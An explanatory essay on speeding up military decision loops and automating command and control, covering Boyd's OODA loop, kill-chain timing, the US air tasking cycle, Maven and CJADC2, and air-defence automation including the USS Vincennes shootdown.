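# Faster military decision loops and the automation of command and control

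## The decision loop and why its slowest step matters

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing armed forces. A commander decides what the forces should do, gives the orders, watches what happens and changes the orders. Armed forces have always tried to do this faster than their enemies. Drones, satellites and data networks now deliver reports faster than staffs can read them. Over several decades, militaries have handed more of the work to computers, first in air defence, where an incoming missile leaves seconds to react, and more recently in finding targets and drafting plans. A person usually still makes the decision to use force, and as the other steps speed up, that decision accounts for a growing share of the remaining delay.

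The US Defense Department defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to that commander for a mission (NIST glossary, *Command and Control*). The definition lists people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures as the means, but doesn't specify which of them does which job. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage, because the definition still works when software takes over a task that a staff officer used to do. They also distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as the situation develops. For example, ordering a unit to hold a bridge is command, and moving a company to the far bank when the enemy appears there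 is control. Software that reorders a headquarters' priorities by itself is therefore exercising control, even if nobody meant to give it that authority.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the part of command and control that ends in a strike. U.S. Air Force doctrine (*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*) divides it into six steps for targets that turn up outside the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor first finds a possible target. Fixing it means identifying it and locating it precisely enough to shoot at, and tracking means keeping it in view. Most of the staff work happens in the "target" step, when officers choose the effect they want, match an aircraft and a weapon to it, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the collateral damage, and obtain approval. A crew then engages the target, and the result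 is assessed using sensors.

During the fix step, the staff also estimate the target's window of vulnerability, which is how long it will stay open to attack. They then have to get through the remaining steps before that time runs out. A time-sensitive target usually means one with a short window, because it is about to move, hide or attack. The U.S. Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements. Staff can save some time by working on several steps at once. An armed drone can often find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and may need much less coordination before it fires. But a crew that loses track of a vehicle has to go back and fix it again, and sometimes find it again.

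*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives clock times for an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein on 7 April 2003, about two weeks into the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater, though Saddam survived. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned, and flying there and dropping the bombs took at most 12, so the aircraft was not the main source of delay. The times don't show how the 48 minutes divided between checking the report, finding an aircraft and approving the strike, so they are weak evidence about the human decision in particular.

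### Boyd's loop

The kill chain describes one side's procedure, whereas John Boyd (1927–1997) wanted to describe a fight, in which each side runs such a procedure and can interfere with the other's. Boyd was an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and then spent about two decades giving briefings on how people win and lose conflicts. He published almost nothing, and his briefing slides did not come out as a book until *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

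The longest of those briefings, "Patterns of Conflict", starts with fighter aircraft. A fighter that can gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, while out-turning it, can pick its engagements and make an attacker overshoot. Boyd generalised from this that, to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet," get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the OODA loop. For example, a pilot observes a glint off the left wing, orients by working out that it is a hostile jet beginning a turn, decides to break right, and acts. The pilot then observes the opponent's response, and the cycle repeats.

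Boyd was using the expression by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on a website devoted to his ideas, and as late as 1989 he still described a plain sequence of four steps. The familiar diagram comes from his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", which was very short. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates the sketch to 28 June 1995 and notes that orientation is at its centre. A printing error cut the drawing short in the 2018 book, but Air University's *Errata* restores it. The full version puts five things inside orientation: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", Boyd's term for pulling ideas apart and recombining them. The decision box is also labelled "hypothesis" and the action box "test". Two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control"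 run from orientation, one back to observation and the other straight to action, so a practised pilot can act without stopping to make an explicit choice.

Boyd considered orientation the most important step. In "Organic Design for Command and Control", a 1987 briefing, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military word for the focal point of an effort, and argued that it shapes how people observe, decide and act. A crew that expects an attack will tend to see one in an ambiguous radar return, and deciding and acting faster does not correct that bias.

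In the same briefing, Boyd equated the OODA loop with the command-and-control loop and openly opposed solving command problems with equipment. He listed recent failures, among them Desert I, the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, computers and displays, all tied into one giant system. He proposed instead to put people with different skills through many varied situations together until they shared a picture of what was going on. They would then need to say less to each other, which would save time. Boyd's loop so often turns up in arguments for automating command, which is a little odd, since the speed he had in mind came from trust between officers.

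### Does the faster side win?

INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, notes that people often oversimplify Boyd's ideas to "the shorter OODA loop always wins." TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) concedes that Boyd often suggested as much. The slogan suits network-centric warfare, the American doctrine of the late 1990s that linking sensors, commanders and weapons yields faster action.

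Boyd, though, wanted tempo to confuse the adversary. On one slide of "Patterns of Conflict", the commander has to compress his own time and stretch out the adversary's. He does the stretching by clouding or distorting what the adversary observes and by obstructing what the adversary does. If it works, events look both menacing and ambiguous, so the adversary over-reacts to some and under-reacts to others, and eventually its organisation breaks down. In the closing slides, quickness is one item on a list that also includes being more subtle, indistinct and irregular. The Mongol army was the sort of example Boyd favoured. It beat larger forces by moving fast, scouting well, and spreading terror and rumour ahead of itself so that it seemed to be everywhere.

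The two readings give different answers in an invented case from Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*. Side B runs through its loops faster than side A, but A can follow how B is interpreting events and B can't do the same to A. A therefore sets the pace, and Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop even though B cycles faster. The essay allows that B's speed might still win back the initiative if A fails to press its advantage. On this account, speed helps, but it helps much less when a side has misunderstood the fight. TaoSecurity's piece adds that a side that reacts very fast but is constantly surprised has evidently learned nothing from its observations.

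Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop is a good guide to military uses of AI. A side can go through its own loop so quickly that its actions no longer respond to what the adversary is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the right moment. Daniels also questions whether a model of two pilots in a duel applies to a headquarters, where many people work in loops of different lengths that depend on each other. Boyd thought it did, and applied it to whole armies. He supported this by using the loop to interpret military history from Sun Tzu to the blitzkrieg, but he didn't measure how long either side took to decide. His evidence is suggestive, but it can't settle how much a given number of minutes is worth. Richard and colleagues add that the loop describes a single decision-maker and leaves out who needs whose permission, which matters for automation.

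### The arithmetic of loop time

Clock time still counts, whatever Boyd's slides meant. A missile launcher that drives away after half an hour is gone, however well its hunters understand its crew. The simplest way to reason about this is to treat loop time, the time from a first observation to the action taken on it, as a sum:

T = collecting + processing + deciding + acting

Collecting means gathering sensor data, and processing means using that data to identify an object and locate it. The four terms resemble Boyd's four steps, but processing is much narrower than orientation, which affects every step in Boyd's scheme.

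The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose the four steps take 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes. Better sensors, software and weapons then make every step except the decision ten times faster, while a person still makes the decision at the old pace. The last column shows the times if the decision also becomes ten times faster.

| | Original | All but the decision ten times faster | Decision ten times faster too |
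|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 40 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Processing | 30 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Deciding | 20 min | 20 min | 2 min |
| Acting | 10 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 100 min | 28 min | 10 min |
| Decision's share of the total | 20% | 71% | 20% |
| Chance the target is still there | 4% | 39% | 72% |

Making three of the four steps ten times faster makes the whole loop only about 3.6 times faster. Even if those three steps took no time, the loop would still last 20 minutes, so it could never become more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. With the tenfold speedup, the unchanged decision step, originally only the third-longest, grows from a fifth of the loop's total time to nearly three quarters.

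The bottom row is based on the further assumption that targets of this kind stay in place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave in any minute, however long they have already stayed. The chance that one is still there after T minutes is then exp(−T/30). The original 100-minute loop therefore reaches about 4% of targets before they leave, and the faster 28-minute loop reaches about 39%, which is why armed forces spend so much on speed.

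It also shows why speeding up the other steps puts more pressure on the person making the decision. If a reform halves the decision time from 20 minutes to 10, the total in the original loop falls from 100 minutes to 90 and the chance rises from about 4% to 5%, which hardly anyone would notice. In the faster loop, the same reform cuts the total from 28 minutes to 18 and raises the chance from 39% to 55%. Each minute of thinking now lowers the chance by much more, even though the person is no slower than before.

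The model is crude, and some of its simplifications change the answer. Real crews may leave on a fixed schedule. If a launcher always packs up after exactly 25 minutes, a 28-minute loop never catches it and a 24-minute loop always does, so a small time saving matters only if it brings the loop under 25 minutes. The model also has each step wait for the one before. If the staff could do all their checking while the sensors were still working, the improved loop would take 21 minutes and the chance of catching the launcher would be about 50%. That is an upper limit, because the staff cannot properly approve a strike before the target has been identified.

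An opponent can also lengthen the decision step. *Patterns of Conflict* is largely about how to do this, and *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from the Marine Corps University, argues that even mild uncertainty and doubt make decisions slower and worse. Decoys that double the decision time to 40 minutes would push the improved loop back up to 48 minutes and the chance down to 20%. A force that has automated every other step is quite exposed to such deception, because most of its remaining time is spent on the step that doubt affects most.

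The formula's largest omission is error. It counts a strike on the wrong building as a success because the building will still be there. According to the U.S. Air Force, "With compression of the decision cycle comes increased risk" because there is less time to coordinate. It lists risks that commanders have to weigh against arriving too late, including hitting friendly troops, harming non-combatants, breaking the rules of engagement, using an unsuitable weapon and pulling aircraft away from planned missions. Some of the 20 minutes is probably waste, such as waiting for a phone call, but some is checking that catches mistakes, and timing the process doesn't distinguish between them.

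### Review capacity

The calculations so far have covered one target. A headquarters handles many, and the limit is then how much attention it has available. The time available to review each item is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of items.

In another invented case, ten reviewers work an eight-hour shift, which gives them 4,800 minutes in total. They can spend the full 20 minutes on each target if 240 possible targets come in, but only two minutes on each if software makes the search ten times more productive and 2,400 come in. Keeping the 20-minute standard would then take a hundred reviewers, and few armies plan to hire 90 more.

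If a headquarters receives more work than it can handle and doesn't shorten its checks, a queue forms. Ten people who spend 20 minutes on each item can clear 30 items an hour. If 40 arrive every hour, the queue grows by ten an hour. After three hours, a new item has 30 others ahead of it and waits an hour. That wait extends the 28-minute loop to 88 minutes, by which time there is a 5% chance that the target is still there. A workload only a third above capacity has removed nearly all the benefit of the new equipment. In practice, staff seem more likely to spend less time on each item, because a hasty check is much harder to notice than a queue.

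Richard and colleagues describe this danger in a hypothetical scenario where software continuously proposes new tasks for military units. The software's rate of output, not the size of the staff, determines how many proposals each officer has to monitor, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates rise in that setting. This may be because the software is getting better or because the officers have got used to pressing the button, and an outsider can't tell which from the approval rate alone. They therefore recommend recording the cases in which people reject a proposal, along with their reasons. The scenario is a thought experiment with no data from a real headquarters, but its reasoning about the time available to officers is hard to dispute.

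### Where the person stands

Military writers classify automated systems by the role a person plays. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the machine's actions. The Washington Times (2024) gives examples of the first two. Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket and predicts its path, then a human decides whether to launch an interceptor. Some US Navy ships carry defences that detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without being told to, though a person can override them. An ordinary sea mine is a much older example of the third, since nobody approves its explosion or can stop it.

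A human in the loop adds time to each decision cycle. A human on the loop adds none, because the machine doesn't wait, and the person can intervene only between noticing what it is about to do and the moment when it can no longer be stopped. If that interval is ten seconds and the supervisor needs thirty to understand the display, the power to intervene is only formal. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who holds formal authority, but not how long the person has, what the person can see, or how many other items are waiting.

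A decision-support system is designed to sort data or recommend an action and leave the formal decision to a person. It can still strongly influence the outcome, since someone who sees only the top five items on a ranked list will never choose the sixth. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, increases that influence. Richard and colleagues argue that if people approve nearly everything the software proposes, the software has in effect taken over the decision.

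Pre-authorization also removes the wait. A commander sets conditions in advance, and the machine may act without further approval whenever they are met. A human still decides, but earlier, about a class of situations, and without seeing the particular one that arises. Armed forces have long done something similar with people. The U.S. Air Force lets commanders pass engagement authority to aircrews, along with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon, and it expects much faster reactions when commanders have settled priorities and intent before any target appears. A pilot with this authority who sees a school bus where the briefing described a launcher can hold fire even if every written criterion is met. A machine with the same authority will hold fire only if someone anticipated the bus or built the machine to recognise that something is wrong.

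## The American air tasking cycle: from a 72-hour plan to strikes within minutes

In American-led wars, even a pilot with authority to pick a target flies on a schedule written days earlier. This schedule, the air tasking order, covers every air mission over a 24-hour period. It lists aircraft, call signs, radio frequencies, targets, times over target, and the tanker that will refuel each aircraft. The staff of an air operations center write the order. The US Air Force's manual for these centers, *AFMAN13-1AOCV3* (2024), lists five divisions: strategy, combat plans, combat operations, intelligence and air mobility. The strategy and combat plans divisions do most of the writing, in a process called the joint air tasking cycle that nominally takes 72 hours.

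### Seventy-two hours, stage by stage

The timetable comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American services' shared doctrine on targeting. The timetable counts down to when aircraft start carrying out the order.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Directive with the air commander's priorities |
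| Target development | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | One ranked list of targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Master air attack plan |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Air tasking order, airspace order and special instructions |
| Execution | From 0 | 24 hours | The missions themselves |
| Assessment | During and after | Continuous | Damage reports for later target lists |

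Target development and weaponeering overlap by 12 hours, so the headquarters work takes 60 hours. Squadrons then have 12 hours between the order's release and the start of flying to plan their missions in detail.

In the first stage, the overall commander issues guidance and the air commander turns it into priorities for one day's flying. Land, naval and air staffs then nominate targets that fit those priorities, and the air operations center merges the nominations. The next step, weaponeering, is choosing a weapon to suit the target and the damage the commander wants. Putting a building out of use for a few days may take a different bomb from destroying its contents. Each weapon then needs an aircraft that can get it through the local air defences, a qualified crew, and often escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security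 and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain that planners often can't find the best match for every target and have to repeat the process. They date the 72-hour timeline to the Vietnam War and think it has survived because the planning is complicated and the tools are limited.

In their 2005 thesis, *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson worked through the process hour by hour. They could find no complete timetable, so they built one from a 920-page manual and interviews, assuming a big war with 600 sorties (individual flights) a day. In their timetable, nominations are due 53 hours before flying. Staff spend five hours reviewing and merging them, and the draft list then goes through three meetings that end at hour 43. The air commander approves it in a briefing between hours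 40 and 39. The attack planners meet at hour 36 and have their plan approved by hour 24, and the order goes out at hour 12.

If a unit nominates a new target just before the deadline, aircraft can hit it 53 to 77 hours later, depending on when in the day's flying the strike takes place. Missing the deadline by a minute moves the target to the next day's order and extends the wait to between 77 and 101 hours.

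Meanwhile the same staff are working on other days' orders. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at least five usually exist at once, from the one that crews have just flown to one that is still a set of objectives. Conner and colleagues added up the working hours across five overlapping cycles and found that, at peak times, the team that starts the attack plan and the team that produces the final order would each need twice their allotted people. They used notional task lengths and treat their graphs as showing only orders of magnitude, but the basic problem doesn't depend on exact figures. They compare the process to a factory line, where each machine can only work on what the previous one has passed along. A team can make up part of a delay by hurrying, but a late directive still tends to produce a late order.

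### Targets that moved

A fixed target such as a bridge will usually still be there after 72 hours, but a mobile missile launcher may not be. In January 1991, Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles from vehicles that came out of hiding, launched and hid again within minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* describes. Commanders marked out "Scud boxes" to narrow the search, and by day they gave much of the hunting to A-10 attack planes. Satellites detected launches quickly enough to give people downrange six minutes' warning, but *The Iraqi File*, in the same magazine, reports that it normally took several hours to process the intelligence, deliver it to combat units and get aircraft airborne. By then the launcher had invariably gone.

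*Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, summarises a Pentagon study which estimated that a launcher could move five miles in ten minutes, leaving an aircraft up to 78 square miles to search. That area grows with the square of the delay. At the same speed, a launcher with an hour's head start could be anywhere within 30 miles, an area of about 2,800 square miles. Roads and terrain would have reduced the search area considerably, but the simple loop-time formula doesn't account for having to start the search again.

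UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The Pentagon argued that the hunt had still reduced launches, which fell from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day in the remaining 33. That is plausible, since crews that fear aircraft spend longer hiding, but Iraq may also have been saving its missiles. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey called the suppression of the launchers the "most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect" of the campaign (quoted in secretaryrofdefenserock's *Square Peg in a Round Hole*).

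Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air staff set up a cell for time-sensitive targets and rehearsed the hunt for them three or four times at Nellis, an air base in Nevada. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, quotes an assessment that more than 2,000 staff supported the cell. In a practice called dynamic targeting, officers could divert aircraft that were already flying or on alert instead of waiting for the next tasking order.

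Air Force Magazine (2003) reported attacks on 156 time-sensitive targets: 102 related to weapons of mass destruction, 50 to leadership and 4 to terrorists. It also reported attacks on 686 "dynamic" targets, which were mobile and important. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) gives the same numbers but describes the 686 as aircraft whose missions changed, so it isn't clear whether the Air Force was counting targets or aircraft.

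The attempt to kill Saddam Hussein took an hour, which was fast by the standards of 1991, but many of the reports that the cell acted on were wrong. *Off Target* (Human Rights Watch, 2003) found that none of the 50 strikes on leaders killed its intended target. The Americans often relied on satellite phone signals, which located a phone only to within about 100 metres. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that most of the other time-sensitive strikes were meant to hit, though some of those strikes may have hit real missile equipment.

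Dynamic targeting also doesn't shorten the 72-hour cycle. It depends on the few aircraft that planners can hold in reserve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a problem that one of them saw repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, the commander of the invasion. A couple of dozen targets that his staff already knew about would suddenly become urgent. There were too many for the reserve aircraft, and the orders for the next two days were too far along to change, so Franks had to wait three or four days to strike them.

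Most of the air effort in 2003 avoided this problem. About 78 percent of it went to supporting ground forces through close air support and "kill box" missions, according to Air Force Magazine. A kill box is a marked area in which crews look for targets on arrival. Planners could therefore use the 72 hours to get aircraft, bombs and fuel to the right place without naming each target, which seems a much better use of a plan written three days ahead.

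### Speed of command

By then the American armed forces had a theory of how to do better, which Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, an adviser to the Joint Staff, had set out in *Network-Centric Warfare* (1998). They argued that military power increasingly came from the links between ships, aircraft and ground units rather than from each one alone. Much of their argument came from business. Wal-Mart, for instance, sent sales data straight from its tills to its suppliers, who could then restock the shelves without waiting for a buyer at headquarters. Cebrowski and Garstka also cited Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network grows roughly with the square of the number of its members.

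Cebrowski and Garstka used "speed of command" to mean turning better information into an advantage before the enemy can respond. In their account, a force first gets a much clearer picture than its opponent. Its scattered units then strike together without gathering in one place. The strikes come so close together that the enemy loses one option after another and can't recover, which they called "lock-out".

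To achieve this, they wanted units to coordinate among themselves, using a shared picture and the commander's intent. When headquarters directs everything from the top, fighting proceeds in steps, and the enemy can recover in the pauses while staff plan the next step. An air tasking cycle that issues one order a day is an extreme example. If units organise themselves from below, the pauses shrink and Boyd's loop, they wrote, "appears to disappear". Their evidence included the US Seventh Fleet, which cut its planning from days to hours around the time of the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. But the fleet didn't have to fight, so the episode doesn't show how useful faster planning is against an enemy who interferes.

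Iraq was a harder test. H. R. McMaster, then an Army officer, argued in *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) that plans for future war assumed near-complete knowledge of the enemy, which an adaptive enemy would never allow. David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes an American battalion that seized a bridge over the Euphrates in April 2003. Its commander had a report of one Iraqi brigade on the way, but three came, with at least 25 tanks and several thousand soldiers. Headquarters farther back had plenty of data, but the radio relays that carried large files worked only when stationary, and the units at the front kept moving. The battalion still won, more because of its tanks than the network. Cebrowski and Garstka could fairly reply that the army had not finished building the network, but it worked best for people far from the fighting when it should have put the units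 at the front first.

### More sites, more links

The square in Metcalfe's law comes from counting possible connections. A network with n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and someone has to maintain each connection it uses. If an air force moves its aircraft from four large bases to sixteen small ones, so that a single missile salvo can't destroy them all on the ground, the number of pairs rises from 6 to 120. Few of those pairs need a direct link, because most traffic will go through a central headquarters, but the headquarters will receive sixteen reports on fuel, bombs and crews instead of four. Aircraft from several sites may also have to meet the same tanker at the same time.

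More sites also tighten the deadlines. If each site has a 95% chance of reporting on time, independently of the others, all four report on time on 81% of days, but all sixteen on only 44%. Planners can demand the reports earlier, which gives each site less time and makes the data older by the time planners use it, or they can start with some reports missing and repair the plan later. Both options are worse when units move often to avoid attack, because an old report may describe a site that the aircraft have already left.

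An enemy will also attack the links, and the Atlantic Council advises American forces to expect jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. Losing the links would affect planners as well as aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force, an air operations center typically has too few people for wartime targeting and relies on "reachback", or work by staff outside the theatre. During the first phase of the 2011 intervention in Libya, a single targeting center developed about 75% of the targets and 90% of the weaponeering solutions, according to Major General Margaret Woodward, who praised the arrangement. Libya presumably had little means of cutting the links that the arrangement depended on.

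### CJADC2

The Pentagon's current attempt to connect everything is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which dates from 2019. It is close to what Cebrowski and Garstka wanted, with space, cyberspace and allies added. In a hypothetical example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects a target and transmits the data for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike. One working piece is the Joint Fires Network, an Indo-Pacific Command prototype that gives services and allies tools for coordinating strikes and a shared picture of targets. CJADC2 as a whole "is not itself a system", according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

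That has made progress hard to judge. In January 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had not yet defined which existing systems would contribute or what new ones it needed. In April 2025, six years into the effort, GAO found the services pursuing projects "largely in isolation" and without clear goals. It warned that they would probably deliver the capability much more slowly and less efficiently, "if at all". Nobody was dealing with several problems that cut across the services, among which CSIS mentions duplicated work, restrictive data rules and limited awareness of the lessons from experiments. GAO made three recommendations, including a framework to guide the effort.

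Without the missing framework, it is hard to tell whether new technology speeds up strikes. A service can show that its new link sends a target's coordinates in a second, but the bombs may not arrive any sooner. To find out, someone would have to time the whole loop before and after the link was added, across services that each own only part of it.

The Pentagon has since started to fund particular products. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, become a permanent program, and called AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of the CJADC2 strategy. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network. A product is easier to buy and test than a concept, but it still needs data from hundreds of units, and buying the software doesn't oblige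 those units to share it.

### Where the hours go

In the Army, 20 people using Maven reportedly did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco start from this example to ask which other staff work could shrink in the same way, and they choose two cases.

Artillery units that get targets faster also run out of shells sooner. To resupply them, staff have to forecast demand, collect reports of what each unit has left, write an order and plan the deliveries. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the coordination happens by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the planned targets. Under the proposal, it would also hold data on stocks, transport and road conditions, so that it could keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to review. The projected time to produce a delivery plan is minutes. The trucks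 would still take as long to drive, and in many cases they may well be the slowest step.

In recent practice, staff have built the target list for the air tasking cycle in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different headquarters drift apart. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another works from yesterday's copy, a crew can bomb it. A shared database would reduce that danger and save time. Another proposal is to use scheduling software like that of parcel companies, which could cut the time needed to match aircraft to missions from 12 to 18 hours to a few, and make producing the final order almost automatic. Planners could then add targets after the list closes at hour 36 without reworking much of the plan by hand, as they must now. Experienced people would still choose weapons and plan individual missions.

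These gains would be large, but they wouldn't cut the cycle from days to minutes. If matching aircraft to missions fell to three hours and producing the order to one, the cycle would shrink by 14 to 20 hours and still take more than two days. The paper also forecasts savings on the target list but gives no figure. Its estimates are less solid than the Maven comparison suggests, because neither of the proposed systems exists and the 12 to 18 hours come from the 2005 thesis. The parcel analogy is also generous, since delivery vans don't come under fire, a difference the paper acknowledges for the Army's trucks.

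They are more convincing about the obstacles. In their example, a target needs four long-range cruise missiles, and a squadron has two F-35s that can each carry two, with a pilot for each. Only the squadron has records of whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, so the software can't check and someone has to call and ask. They found the same problem with fuel, spare parts and truck drivers, and concluded that access to such data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. The data's owners worry that outsiders will misread it or find errors. About twenty years ago, a Pentagon review called for common data standards. The armed forces have since become much better at sharing intelligence and unit locations, but have made little progress on these more mundane records. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered them to open up their data again.

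People account for most of the 72 hours, but only a small part of that time goes to making decisions. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in 2026 that before such software, 97 percent of the time went on gathering data and 3 percent on analysing it. He has an interest in the comparison, and the figures are surely rough, but the timetable from Conner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The air commander's briefing on the target list takes one hour, and the three meetings before it take about four. Approving the list instantly would therefore save one hour out of 72. The 28-minute loop in the earlier arithmetic was different because fast sensors and software had already eliminated nearly all the delays except the decision itself.

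If better data did the same for air tasking, the reviews would be the obvious place to save more time. Conner and colleagues already call the three meetings "largely redundant". But in one of them, lawyers check the draft list against the law of war and allies raise their objections. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that fast software may lead commanders to underestimate how much time and how many people a hard judgement needs, and that staff may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has done it. The phone call to the squadron is also an informal check, since the person who answers may know that one of the two aircraft broke down that morning.

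## Air defence with seconds to decide: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

An air tasking order can wait for a meeting, but a ship under missile attack can't. That is the main reason why armed forces automated air defence decades before they tried to automate planning or the search for targets. The time a crew has depends on three quantities:

t = (R − r) / v

An air-defence crew has a time of (R − r) / v to decide, where R is the range at which radar detects the attacker, r is the range by which the crew must fire, and v is the closing speed. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes detected an aircraft at 47 nautical miles and fired at it from 10. The aircraft closed at an average of about 5.3 nautical miles a minute, so the crew had 37 / 5.3, or about seven minutes.

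Suppose a missile skims the waves at 10 nautical miles a minute. The curve of the Earth hides it until it is 15 miles away, and the ship must fire before it comes within 5 miles. The crew has one minute, or ten seconds per missile if six arrive together. Even good officers could not complete a three- or four-minute approval procedure in that time.

Much of the work also suits a computer. Working out where an interceptor will meet a fast target is arithmetic that people do far too slowly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on and off with the US Army's Patriot system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Identifying the target is harder to automate. The radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one.

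### From manual to automatic fire

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers, linking radar, computers and missiles. Patriot is the Army's counterpart on land, with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Both let the crew choose how much to automate, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET at Georgetown University, compares their modes. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a stored rule that operators can switch on.

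| What the computer does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects; operators identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Also labels tracks friend, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Also picks out threats and prompts the crew to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Also fires, unless someone stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

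The Navy's Phalanx, a close-in defence gun, can also fire by itself. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, groups all three as weapons that can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person pulling the trigger each time. But a weapon in automatic mode doesn't necessarily fire by itself. On the day of the Vincennes disaster, one of the ship's Phalanx guns was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

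According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot hardly mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Crews switched it on in 1991 because Scuds flew too fast for the semi-automatic mode. By 2002, CSET notes, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

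### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. At 10:17 local time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Navy investigators used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what happened next (US Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

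| Local time | Range, nautical miles | Altitude in Aegis, feet | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just airborne | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The air-warfare officer proposes to fire at 20 miles; someone else calls out that it may be an airliner |
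| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator begins to report a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

The Airbus had been climbing steadily inside its assigned airway when the missiles struck it 8 miles from the ship, killing all 290 people on board.

Rogers had much less than seven minutes to decide. He learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

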